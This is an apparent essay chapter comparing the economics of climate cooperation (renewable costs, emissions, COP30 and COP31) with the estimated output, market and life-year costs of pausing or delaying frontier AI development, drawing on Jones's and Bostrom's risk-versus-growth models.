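*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) gives the costs of plants that opened each year. It was written for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that also promotes renewable energy. The 2010 figures below are approximate because they are calculated from the report's rounded percentages.

| 2025 dollars | 2010 | 2025 | Change |
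|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, per megawatt hour | 400 | 44 | −89% |
| Onshore wind power, per megawatt hour | 114 | 33 | −71% |
| Offshore wind power, per megawatt hour | 211 | 78 | −63% |
| Four-hour grid battery, per kilowatt hour of storage | 2,800 | 140 | −95% |

The electricity figures are levelised costs. A levelised cost is a plant's total lifetime cost, including the return its investors require, divided by all the electricity it will produce, with later years discounted in both totals. In 2025 an average solar plant cost $667 per kilowatt to build and ran at 16% of its maximum output, so each kilowatt produced about 1.4 megawatt hours a year. If the plant lasts 25 years and investors want a 5% return, repaying them takes $47 a year per kilowatt, or $34 per megawatt hour. Upkeep adds a little more. If investors want 10%, the repayment alone rises to $52 per megawatt hour.

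Solar panels that are a good buy in one country can therefore be too expensive in another. Solar plants were about 6% cheaper to build in 2025 than in 2024, but their electricity cost the same because financing had become more expensive. In IRENA's model, national conditions such as interest rates and sovereign risk account for 56% of the variation in financing costs, while the technology accounts for only 24%.

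A levelised cost ignores when the electricity arrives, so a megawatt hour on a sunny afternoon counts the same as one on a windless winter evening. It also leaves out most of the cost of new power lines and of backup plants for when the wind drops. These omissions matter little when solar supplies 5% of a country's electricity, but a great deal when it supplies half.

IRENA now estimates the cost of "firm" power, from plants with enough batteries to supply electricity around the clock. At sunny sites, firm solar power with 95% reliability fell from over $100 per megawatt hour in 2020 to less than $85 in 2025. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) gives a range of $54 to $82, compared with $70 to $85 for new coal plants in China and over $100 for new gas plants. But Dardour and colleagues put new gas power at $50 to $60 where gas is cheap. At 95% reliability,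 the shortfall also adds up to about 18 days a year, and a cloudy northern country would need much more storage than a desert.

More than 90% of the large-scale renewable capacity that opened in 2025 produced electricity for less than the cheapest new fossil alternative. This figure overstates how often renewables are cheaper, because developers mostly build where they expect to make money. It also compares new plants only with other new plants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firm solar power costs $60 per megawatt hour and power from a new coal plant costs $75, but an existing coal plant needs only $35 for fuel and upkeep. A country that needs more electricity saves $15 per megawatt hour by choosing solar, so its cost of restraint, c, is below zero. A country that closes its coal plant early and replaces it with the same solar power pays $25 more per megawatt hour, so its c is well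 above zero.

### How costs fell and who paid

Much of the fall in cost came from learning by doing. As companies make more of something, they waste less material, build larger factories and fix problems they could not have foreseen. For many technologies, the cost drops by a roughly constant percentage each time the total ever produced doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. A common estimate for solar panels is 20% per doubling, so three doublings roughly halve the cost (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

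The world's solar capacity has doubled about six times since 2010. If costs had fallen by 20% with each doubling, they would have dropped by 74% in total, but the cost of building a solar plant fell by 88%. Some of the extra fall came from oversupply rather than learning. According to Dardour and colleagues, panel prices dropped by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024 mainly because Chinese companies had built so many factories that they were selling panels at close to the cost of production. China is now consolidating the industry, and investment in clean-technology factories worldwide has roughly halved since 2023. IRENA projects that the cost of building solar plants will fall by another 40% by 2035, and that of onshore wind farms by another 20%, which is much slower than before.

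Battery prices rose a little in 2026 after a long decline. McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* reports that the average price of lithium-ion battery packs in an annual survey by the research firm BloombergNEF fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 increase was the second annual rise since the survey began, and that packs still cost 92% less than in 2010 after inflation. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* attributes the rise to trade disruptions and soaring demand for energy storage. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027.

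Learning by doing requires somebody to buy the product while it is still expensive. Japan subsidised rooftop solar in the 1990s. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years and charged the cost to other electricity users. Spain and Italy set up similar schemes, and European demand drew in Chinese manufacturers, who also had cheap loans from state banks. China later subsidised its own solar farms, wind farms and electric cars. Denmark paid for much of the early development of wind power, and Britain and Germany paid for much of the early offshore wind.

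These countries paid to lower the cost of restraint, c, for everyone. In the model of states funding research together, no state gains by being the only one to contribute, so Germany's decision to pay is somewhat puzzling. Its strong green movement and hopes for a new export industry help explain the decision, although most of that industry ended up in China.

Climate treaties contributed less to cheaper solar, wind and batteries than the ozone treaty did to CFC substitutes. Germany had accepted a Kyoto target by 2000, but the protocol did not take effect until 2005, and the Paris Agreement followed in 2015. UNEP credits Paris with helping to spur renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). That is plausible for the years since 2015. But a few governments got solar started with their own subsidies and no assurance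 that others would follow, whereas under the ozone treaty all CFC producers in rich countries faced binding limits.

### Clean energy has spread faster than emissions have fallen

Even if clean energy spreads, emissions may not fall, and if they do, states may not be cooperating any more than before. Clean energy has clearly spread. In 2025 the world added over 690 gigawatts of renewable capacity, almost all of it solar and wind, and China alone built 440 gigawatts. Renewables, including hydropower, have just overtaken coal in generating the world's electricity, though coal still provides about half of China's. Xinhua's *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026), a report on UNEP's latest assessment, notes that solar capacity grew seven times as much between 2013 and 2025 as people expected in 2015.

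Growth in global emissions has slowed, but emissions have not started to fall. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces UNEP's summary, which puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. Emissions grew by 0.8% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year before that. Over the decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

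Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement may fall slightly in 2026. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a drop of 0.4%, with a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. The main reason is a 1.9% drop in emissions from oil, which the project links to the conflict with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Emissions from coal are still rising. Adding deforestation and other land-use changes brings total carbon dioxide emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

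Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports an estimate by the Global Carbon Project's scientists that growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. If demand kept rising at the same rate, clean energy would have to grow about one and a half times as fast to stop emissions rising. UNEP calculates that solar and wind avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about a tenth of the world's fossil emissions. These estimates count against the view that clean energy mostly adds to fossil energy instead of replacing it, although that view has precedents. For example, the world burns far more coal now than it did when oil overtook coal in the 1960s.

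Clean energy has mostly added to the world's energy supply, but in many countries it has replaced fossil fuels. Over the past decade, emissions from electricity fell in 90 countries, while total emissions fell in 63. We would expect this gap if cheap substitutes matter, because they are cheapest in electricity.

### Pledges and conferences

Cooperation is harder to measure than emissions, because a country's pledge under the Paris Agreement may only describe what it would have done anyway. About two thirds of countries have submitted new pledges, which UNEP estimates would cut emissions by 11% to 15% between 2025 and 2035 if they were all kept. Keeping warming below 2°C would require a 24% cut, and returning it to 1.5°C by the end of the century would require 45%. A second UN report from October, covered in Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*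 (2026), estimates a cut of only 6%.

In a summary of UNEP's report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) points out that countries on course to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than what their current trends would achieve. Cheaper solar, wind and batteries may have made those targets easy to meet, but governments have not responded by setting harder ones. Many other countries would need stronger policies to meet their existing targets.

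When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Current policies would now lead to about 2.8°C, though some of the improvement comes from better projection methods. According to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), keeping every pledge would have limited warming to between 2.3°C and 2.5°C. The 2026 report puts that figure at 2.6°C. Keeping every pledge would therefore reduce warming by only 0.2°C compared with current policies, down from 0.3°C to 0.5°C a year earlier. UNEP attributes the worse outlook mainly to the United States, which left the agreement and dropped its pledge, and to revised estimates of past emissions.

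The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Solar panels and batteries were far cheaper in 2026 than in 2016. The reversals followed changes of president, and the cost of substitutes cannot explain them. The United States also risked little by leaving, because the agreement has no trade penalties like those a country outside the ozone treaty would have faced.

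The other members continued their own cuts. UNEP expected lower emissions elsewhere to outweigh the American policy reversals over the next few years, according to Carbon Brief's coverage of UNEP's 2025 report. States in the model behave this way when c is below b. Cheap substitutes may therefore have made climate action less fragile, even though they did not keep the largest economy in the agreement.

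The yearly UN climate conferences have gone badly. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, the main dispute was over a "roadmap" for moving away from fossil fuels. More than 80 countries supported it, according to press reports cited in Perry World House's *Reflections from COP30*, but several large fossil fuel producers refused. Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions* lists Saudi Arabia and Russia among the states that reportedly treated it as a red line. The final text did not mention fossil fuels, although the 2021 and 2023 conferences had agreed on language about them. Supporters of the roadmap settled for a voluntary process outside the UN talks, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30* report.

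COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, ended without a main agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the final draft because it had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Governments also failed to agree on either a programme for cutting emissions or guidance for future pledges.

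People disagree about who was to blame for this. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a small group of countries for blocking any language on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, blame the European Union in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026). They say the EU threatened to walk out and that many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weak terms on finance.

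These conferences work by consensus, so a failure to agree is weak evidence of what most countries want. However cheap substitutes become, a conference cannot agree to phase out oil until the most reluctant oil exporter accepts it. Countries have done more outside the formal talks. About 80 of them signed up in Antalya to a global target of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035. But the target promotes a substitute without restricting the fuels it replaces, so a country could move towards it by burning coal to charge electric cars.

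A direct test of whether falling costs made governments more ambitious would be better, but it is difficult because solar panels became cheaper for almost every country at about the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. Dugoua had one for the ozone treaty, and could compare CFC substitutes with chemicals that the treaty did not affect. Researchers could compare sunny countries with cloudy ones, or countries with cheap capital with those where it is expensive, but these countries also differ in wealth and in how much coal they have.

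According to UNEP's 2026 report, countries or particular industries within them made 69 large cuts in emissions between 2000 and 2020, and 63 of these came within two years of a new or stricter climate policy. This suggests that cheap technology rarely produced large cuts without help from governments. The argument about substitutes depends on whether governments adopted those policies because the technology had become cheap, which these figures don't show.

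### Importers and exporters

Some economists think costs have already fallen so far that a fast transition to clean energy would save money. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Rupert Way, Matthew Ives and colleagues (2022) used past learning curves to forecast the cost of different energy systems, after testing the method on historical data for more than 50 technologies. They estimated that a fast transition would probably save the world about $12 trillion compared with keeping the fossil system, before counting any climate benefits. If so, the cost of restraint, c, is below zero for the world as a whole, and a fast transition is not really restraint.

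This might not settle the matter for a government, for two reasons. First, the savings depend on costs continuing to fall as production grows, and IRENA now expects slower declines, partly because recent prices were unsustainably low. Second, the savings are a global total over several decades, so a country with old coal plants and expensive credit may still face a positive c, particularly in the first few years.

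*Reframing incentives for climate policy action* (Mercure et al., 2021) argues that countries that import fossil fuels are better off decarbonising whatever other countries do. Exporters with low production costs, such as Saudi Arabia, do best by selling as much as they can before demand shrinks. Exporters with high production costs lose most, because they are left with oil fields and mines that can't compete. On this account, free riding is no longer the main obstacle to climate cooperation. Cheap substitutes reduce importers' cost of restraint but threaten exporters' income, so they can make the two groups disagree more.

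Recent events support the claim about importers. IRENA estimates that Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines avoided buying about $5.7 billion of coal and gas in 2025 by using renewables. The same fuel would have cost $6.5 billion at the prices of spring 2026, during the crisis in the Middle East. An importer benefits from this saving even if it doesn't care about the climate.

The theory fits the conferences less well. It fits the European Union, which imports most of its fossil fuel and pushed hardest for a phase-out, and the exporters Saudi Arabia and Russia, which resisted. But Australia, one of the largest exporters of coal and gas, promised after Belém to keep arguing for a transition away from fossil fuels, and Colombia, which exports coal and oil, agreed to co-host the first summit on how to make that transition. India imports most of its oil but mines a lot of coal, and its fossil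 emissions are set to rise by 4.4% in 2026. Importing fossil fuel seems to give a country a reason to build solar plants, but not necessarily to accept a treaty.

Some people therefore think that climate treaties no longer matter much. China is the strongest example for this view. It accounts for half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles avoid worldwide, and industrial policy and energy security explain most of its investment at least as well as its Paris pledge does. In the model, a state needs no treaty if its cost of restraint (c) is lower than its own benefit from it (b), so an unambitious pledge from such a state may do little harm.

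However, this holds only where c is already low. New power plants often meet that condition, but many existing coal plants do not, and closing them early is probably necessary for emissions to fall by 45% in ten years. Self-interest would eventually get most countries to stop building coal plants, but it gives them much less reason to stop as quickly as would be best for the world, because most of the benefit of moving faster goes to other countries.

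### Disputes over who makes the substitutes

Countries now also compete over cheap substitutes. China built close to two thirds of the world's new solar capacity in 2025 and dominates panel and battery manufacturing. When the United States stayed away from COP30, China used the conference to promote its solar, wind and electric vehicle industries, according to New Energy World. In the International Energy Agency commentary *Global battery markets are growing strongly*, Lombardo, Paoli and colleagues warn that the risks to battery supply are growing along with the market.

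Tariffs and local production rules raise the price of the substitute in the countries that impose them. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026) reports that an average battery pack cost $88 per kilowatt hour in China and $145 in North America in 2026. American prices rose by 16% over the year, while European buyers, who could still get cheap Chinese batteries, paid 4% less than in 2025. China is also phasing out its tax rebate on battery exports, which will end in January 2027.

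Cutting emissions can now mean losing ground to a rival, which was previously a minor concern in climate cooperation. A country that switches to Chinese batteries cuts its emissions cheaply but may lose its own car industry and come to depend on a rival. This dependence is milder than dependence on oil, because a country that can't buy new solar panels still has the old ones, whereas a country that loses its oil supply has to stop driving when its reserves run out. CFC producers also competed over substitutes, but nobody thought that the country with the best refrigerant would gain power over the others.

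### Steel, cement and aviation

Steel, cement and aviation together produce very roughly 15% of the world's carbon dioxide, and their low-carbon substitutes do much worse on the four tests from the ozone treaty's hard cases. Most steelmakers use coal both for heat and to remove oxygen from iron ore. Hydrogen can remove the oxygen instead, but making hydrogen without emissions is expensive. More than half of the carbon dioxide from cement comes from the limestone itself when it is heated, so a kiln run entirely on solar power would still emit it. Batteries are too heavy for long flights, and low-carbon jet fuels have usually cost at least twice as much as kerosene.

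Even so, a high price for the material does not always mean a high cost to its users. A car contains about a tonne of steel, so if clean steel cost $200 more per tonne, a $40,000 car would cost 0.5% more. The same was true of CFC refrigerants. But steelmakers compete on narrow margins, so a country that requires clean steel on its own could lose its steel industry to countries that do not, and the emissions would continue there. An international agreement could prevent this and might cost buyers very little. It would therefore be more useful for steel than for solar power, which countries already have their own reasons to build.

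The closest climate equivalent so far to the ozone treaty's trade restrictions is a European charge on imports. Under the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, importers of steel, cement and a few other products pay for the carbon dioxide that producers abroad emitted in making them. Limiting the charge to these goods partly avoids Barrett's objection that nobody could work out the emissions from making every product. But many developing countries complained about the charge in Antalya, and trade measures of this kind had already divided governments in Belém. The parties to the ozone treaty accepted its trade restrictions when they joined, whereas the European Union adopted its charge without the consent of the countries whose exports it affects.

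## The economic value states would forgo by restraining frontier AI

The cost of restraining frontier AI, c, has to be forecast, whereas a government that wants to require clean steel can get a price from existing plants. Estimates of what AI will add to American output run from less than 1% over ten years to 58% by 2030. Economists disagree about how capable AI will become and how widely people will use it. Their estimates also don't measure what a state would lose by slowing down.

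### What to count as a loss

The loss from restraint is what a country would produce over a stated period with unrestrained development, minus what it would produce under the restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would add $100 billion to annual output in the first year, $200 billion in the second and $300 billion in every year after that. If restraint delays these gains by a year, the country loses $100 billion in each of the first three years and nothing after that. The total loss is $300 billion, the same as going without the full benefit for one year. A permanent halt would cost $600 billion over the first three years and another $300 billion every year after that.

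This example assumes that the whole gain depends on new models. But even under a full halt, businesses would keep finding uses for existing models. If existing models could provide two thirds of the gain on the original schedule, the one-year delay would cost $100 billion instead of $300 billion.

None of this includes r, the rivalry loss, which a state suffers only if its rival carries on.

### What AI has added so far

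Five companies account for most of the spending on AI data centres: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up their investment:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billions of dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

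The percentages are approximate because the companies also build abroad and spend some of the money on things like warehouses. Even so, the 2026 figure is well above the late-1990s peak in telecommunications investment of about 1.5%. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that data centres could need 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, with companies borrowing a growing share of it.

This spending has raised American output much less than its size suggests. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate the last few years without the data-centre boom. He found that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $95 billion a year, mainly because companies import most of the equipment. The total rises to 0.6% when it includes extra spending by people who feel richer because share prices have risen. The economy was already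 close to full employment, so some of the extra demand pushed up interest rates and held back other investment. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026 while investment in housing fell by 3.3%.

A year earlier, Furman's calculations had given a very different impression. He found that the US economy barely grew in the first half of 2025 if investment in data centres and information technology is excluded (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). But this calculation removes that investment and holds everything else constant. Without the boom, Americans would also have imported fewer chips and probably built more houses.

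Both calculations measure the effect of building data centres. Building them is a cost of getting AI, and a country that stopped could eventually put the workers and money to other uses. The lasting benefit has to come from using AI, and national statistics show little sign of it yet. Furman calls the productivity gains "debatable and not large" and leaves them out. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also think the effect on productivity has been small, and that the recent improvement probably has older causes. Their Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, adds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

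So nearly all of c lies in the future. The slow uptake also suggests that firms could still gain a good deal from existing models.

### Two ways of estimating the gains to come

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.7% over ten years. He estimated that AI could be used for roughly a fifth of the tasks in people's jobs, and that companies would find it worthwhile to automate about a quarter of those within ten years, or around 5% of all tasks. He expected AI to cut the cost of those tasks by about 15%, and 15% of 5% is roughly 0.7%.

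GDP would rise somewhat more than productivity, because more productive firms invest more. The estimate relies on studies of what early models could do and leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, so someone who expects AI to speed up research will think it far too low. But it's a reasonable guess at the value of moderately better versions of 2024's models.

Wachter and Wachter use the surge in investment to estimate how much more productive managers think AI has become, reasoning that companies buy equipment only if they expect it to pay for itself. Before the surge, the five companies invested $155 billion a year, enough to maintain a stock of AI equipment worth $620 billion if it wears out at 25% a year. Between 2024 and 2027 they will have invested about $2,450 billion. In the model, a company whose technology becomes twice as productive wants twice as much equipment. After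 allowing for wear, the surge makes sense only if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. AI accounted for about 3% of American output before the surge, so this gain adds roughly 5% to total output.

The investment data support only the initial 5% gain. The higher figures assume that AI productivity has a 50% chance of jumping by the same factor again in each of 2029 and 2030. One more jump brings the total gain to about 20% of GDP, and two bring it to 58%. The probability-weighted average is about 26%. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty.

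Even that 5% depends on managers being right. Wachter and Wachter point out that companies overbuilt fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s and may be making the same mistake now. They add that companies in a winner-take-all race tend to invest too much because each hopes to take customers from the others. Those gains are worth a lot to the winner but little to the country, so investment may overstate c even if every manager judges the technology correctly. When they repeated the calculation assuming that each company expected to be the only survivor, it still required AI productivity to have at least doubled. The race is therefore less likely to explain the whole surge, but all five companies could still be too optimistic.

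The timing of these jumps matters more than their size for judging restraint. In the model, the jump that produces the 5% gain had already happened by 2024, and the economy is still adjusting to it. A halt on new AI models would leave most of that gain in place. States would mainly forgo the later jumps, which would add another 53% of GDP if both happened and nothing if neither did. In reality, the gains from past and future jumps are harder to separate, because some of today's investment is a bet on future AI models.

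Some people in the industry expect even more. Amodei predicts a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," though he still wants to slow AI development down. Wachter and Wachter translate his prediction into 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total, more than one and a half times the current American economy.

### What a one-year delay would cost

The American economy produces about $31.5 trillion a year. Suppose that AI's contribution grows in equal steps and then levels off, and that restraint delays all of it by one year:

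| Estimated gain from AI | Loss in each year the economy is behind | Total cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% over ten years | $22 billion | $220 billion |
| 5% over four years | $0.4 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| 20% over four years | $1.6 trillion | $6.3 trillion |
| 58% over four years | $4.6 trillion | $18 trillion |

The four years run from 2027 to 2030. Wachter and Wachter spread the same gains over seven years, starting in 2024. Using their period would lower the yearly loss to about $0.24 trillion in the second row and $2.6 trillion in the last, but wouldn't change the totals.

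For any given estimate of the gain, the yearly losses are rough upper bounds. They include the part of the gain that existing models would provide. They also don't subtract the value of anything useful the companies would do with the computers they would have used for training. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, most of those computers would serve customers instead.

The economy might also make up some of the lost time. Chips would keep improving during a pause, and researchers would keep having ideas, so progress afterwards could be faster than it would have been without the pause. Many firms take years to adopt a new tool, so a model that arrives a year late may reach them only a few months late. Finally, GDP includes output that only replaces worn-out equipment. In Wachter and Wachter's scenarios, replacing AI equipment would use up about a fifth of the extra output.

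The totals are less certain to be upper bounds because AI may keep improving after 2030, in which case the economy would stay behind for longer and lose more.

A single 60-day delay would cost about a sixth as much as a year-long one. Amodei's proposed speed limit could cost more because it would apply to each new model in turn, though customers could use the new model during the wait.

The Kyoto Protocol was estimated to cost the United States $325 billion in 1990 dollars, or very roughly $0.8 trillion today. A one-year delay to AI would cost about a quarter of that amount by the lowest estimate in the table, and twice that amount by the next lowest. Whether restraining AI costs more than cutting emissions therefore depends on which AI forecast is right and how long the restraint lasts.

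### Stranded data centres and falling share prices

Investors could lose a lot of money in a sudden pause, but it's easy to count this loss twice. A data centre is worth what it will earn, so if an estimate of lost output already includes what the data centre would have produced, adding the fall in its value counts the same loss again. The money already spent on it is gone with or without a pause. The additional cost comes from disruption. For example, construction workers may need time to find other jobs, and lenders with bad AI loans may lend less to everyone else.

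AI equipment is particularly exposed because it wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the stock reaches about $1.7 trillion after the first jump. If half of it sat idle for a year, that half would lose about $0.2 trillion in value while producing nothing. Owners would probably cut their prices rather than leave the machines idle. They would still lose money, but their customers would gain.

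In May 2026 the investor Peter McCluskey estimated on his blog, Bayesian Investor, how share prices would react to a two-year AI slowdown. He imagined an international agency that slows AI progress to a fifth of its normal speed from the start of 2028, cutting spending on training by 90%. In his central case, the S&P 500 immediately falls by 27.8%, a loss of about $20 trillion, and is still down 17.6% a year later.

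| | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI labs | 69% | 64% |
| Chip makers | 56% | 50% |
| AI applications | 44% | 34% |
| Large cloud companies | 34% | 24% |
| Companies outside AI | 12% | 1% |

These losses depend on a forecast of what would happen without a halt. McCluskey assumes that investors in 2028 will expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040, with annual AI revenue of $200 trillion, more than the world's current annual output. A halt can destroy that much value only if share prices have already risen to reflect those expectations.

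The length of the halt makes little difference in his model, where the immediate fall is 27.5% for a one-year halt and 29.6% for a four-year halt. One reason is that he expects regulation to halve the rate of progress after the halt ends. If a halt only delayed progress by two years, AI revenue in 2040 would match the 2038 level without a halt, about $101 trillion, but his model puts it at $26 trillion. His estimate is therefore for a lasting slowdown and can't be used to infer much about the cost of a short pause that people believe will end.

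A fall in share prices would also reduce output by much less than the wealth lost. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, uses the rule of thumb that households cut their yearly spending by about 2% of the wealth they lose in the stock market. If shares lost $10 trillion in value, households would spend about $200 billion less, or 0.65% of GDP. By the same rule, McCluskey's $20 trillion would reduce spending by at most $400 billion, and by less if foreigners own some of the shares or the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates in response. Furman's model gives a smaller figure for today's economy. If the data-centre boom ended and the AI gains in share prices disappeared, GDP would lose roughly the 0.6% it has gained, but faster than it gained it.

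These costs are similar to those of an ordinary downturn. They could still strongly discourage a government from agreeing to a pause, because they would be immediate and everyone would know the cause.

### What a lower risk is worth

The figures so far leave out the harm that restraint avoids, so they can't show whether restraint is worthwhile. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates the value of avoiding that harm the way EPA valued deaths from skin cancer. American agencies now value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person. For about 340 million Americans, that adds up to $34 trillion.

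By this measure, a small reduction in the chance that AI kills everyone would justify the output lost to a one-year delay. The reduction needed is less than 0.01 percentage points if the delay costs $220 billion, 0.05 points if it costs $1.6 trillion, and about 0.5 points if it costs $18 trillion. These thresholds count only Americans who are already alive.

Jones asks how much to spend on safety research, not how long to wait. His central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, at most half of which spending could remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. In that case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because these inputs are guesses, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but was zero in a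 third of the runs.

Optimal spending on AI safety was zero when the risk was small or when spending did little to reduce it. For example, changing the central case to a starting risk of 0.1%, or to research that was five times less effective, would make any spending a waste. A delay is also worthless if nobody uses the time to make AI safer.

In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones suggested spending at least 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion a year. That is slightly less than the yearly loss from a one-year delay if AI would add 5% to GDP over four years. Jones also called the race between AI labs a prisoner's dilemma. A state that delays alone removes only the risk from its own systems, so the thresholds above are much easier to meet under mutual restraint.

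An older paper weighs risk against growth directly. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the start, and works out the highest risk worth taking. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer:

| Value of each further doubling of income | Highest risk worth taking for 10% growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
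|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the second and third rows, there is a limit to how much better money can make a person's life, so even infinite income would justify a risk of only 7.1% or 2.6%, respectively. Longer lives have no such limit, because dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same kind of loss. If people value money in roughly this way, a state would forgo more in medical progress than in the extra output that most economic estimates measure.

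The first row is also very sensitive to the assumed risk. In a simpler version of the model, where the danger continues for as long as people use the AI, if the yearly risk is 1%, it is best to use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to use the AI at all.

Jones compares using AI with never using it, so these figures are a poor guide to the value states would forgo by pausing. He notes that waiting may be best for as long as safety research can still reduce the risk.

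### Lives lost by waiting

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delaying superintelligence would lose many lives. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from diseases and ageing that an AI far more capable than people might learn to prevent. Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Building it immediately would then raise average life expectancy even with a 97% chance that it killed everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

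Very few people would accept that gamble, and Bostrom doesn't recommend it. He goes on to models in which each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, and in which safety research lowers the risk over time. The basic timing model weighs the people who die during the wait against the catastrophe that the wait makes less likely. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting for a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die of other causes during that year, but they would have survived only if the launch had succeeded, which has an 80% chance. So waiting costs about 2% of the population and saves about 2%, and the best delay is short. His formula gives these results:

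| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

The percentages in the top row are shares of the remaining risk. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research progresses steadily but not very fast. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls, and if it works quickly, a short delay is enough.

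The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.76% of the world's population a year. The actual rate is lower because most people are young or middle-aged and face most of their risk of death decades from now. If the model used the actual rate and let it rise slowly as today's population ages, the best delay in the middle of the table would be about ten years instead of eight months.

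Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. If future generations count too, extinction is far worse than the deaths caused by a delay, and he has argued elsewhere that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. On the other hand, his models assume that a pause works as intended. He lists many ways it could go wrong, such as secret development, a slide into a permanent ban, or a sudden leap in capability when the pause ends and developers can use the hardware built up during it.

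The mathematician Olle Häggström also criticizes Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads it as a case for racing ahead and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion is more mixed. He would move quickly until highly capable systems exist and then possibly pause for months or a few years before using them widely, because researchers learn most about safety when they can study the actual system. This argues against slowing down now but supports an agreement that lets governments pause later.

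### How much safety a year would buy

The lost lives and lost output can be added together in dollars. About three million Americans die each year. If AI would soon prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay caused by restraint would mean 300,000 more deaths, a loss of $3 trillion at $10 million per life. If AI would also add 5% to GDP over four years, the delay would reduce output by at most $1.6 trillion. If each percentage point cut from the risk of extinction is worth $34 trillion, the delay would justify its total cost of up to $4.6 trillion by lowering that risk by about 0.14 points.

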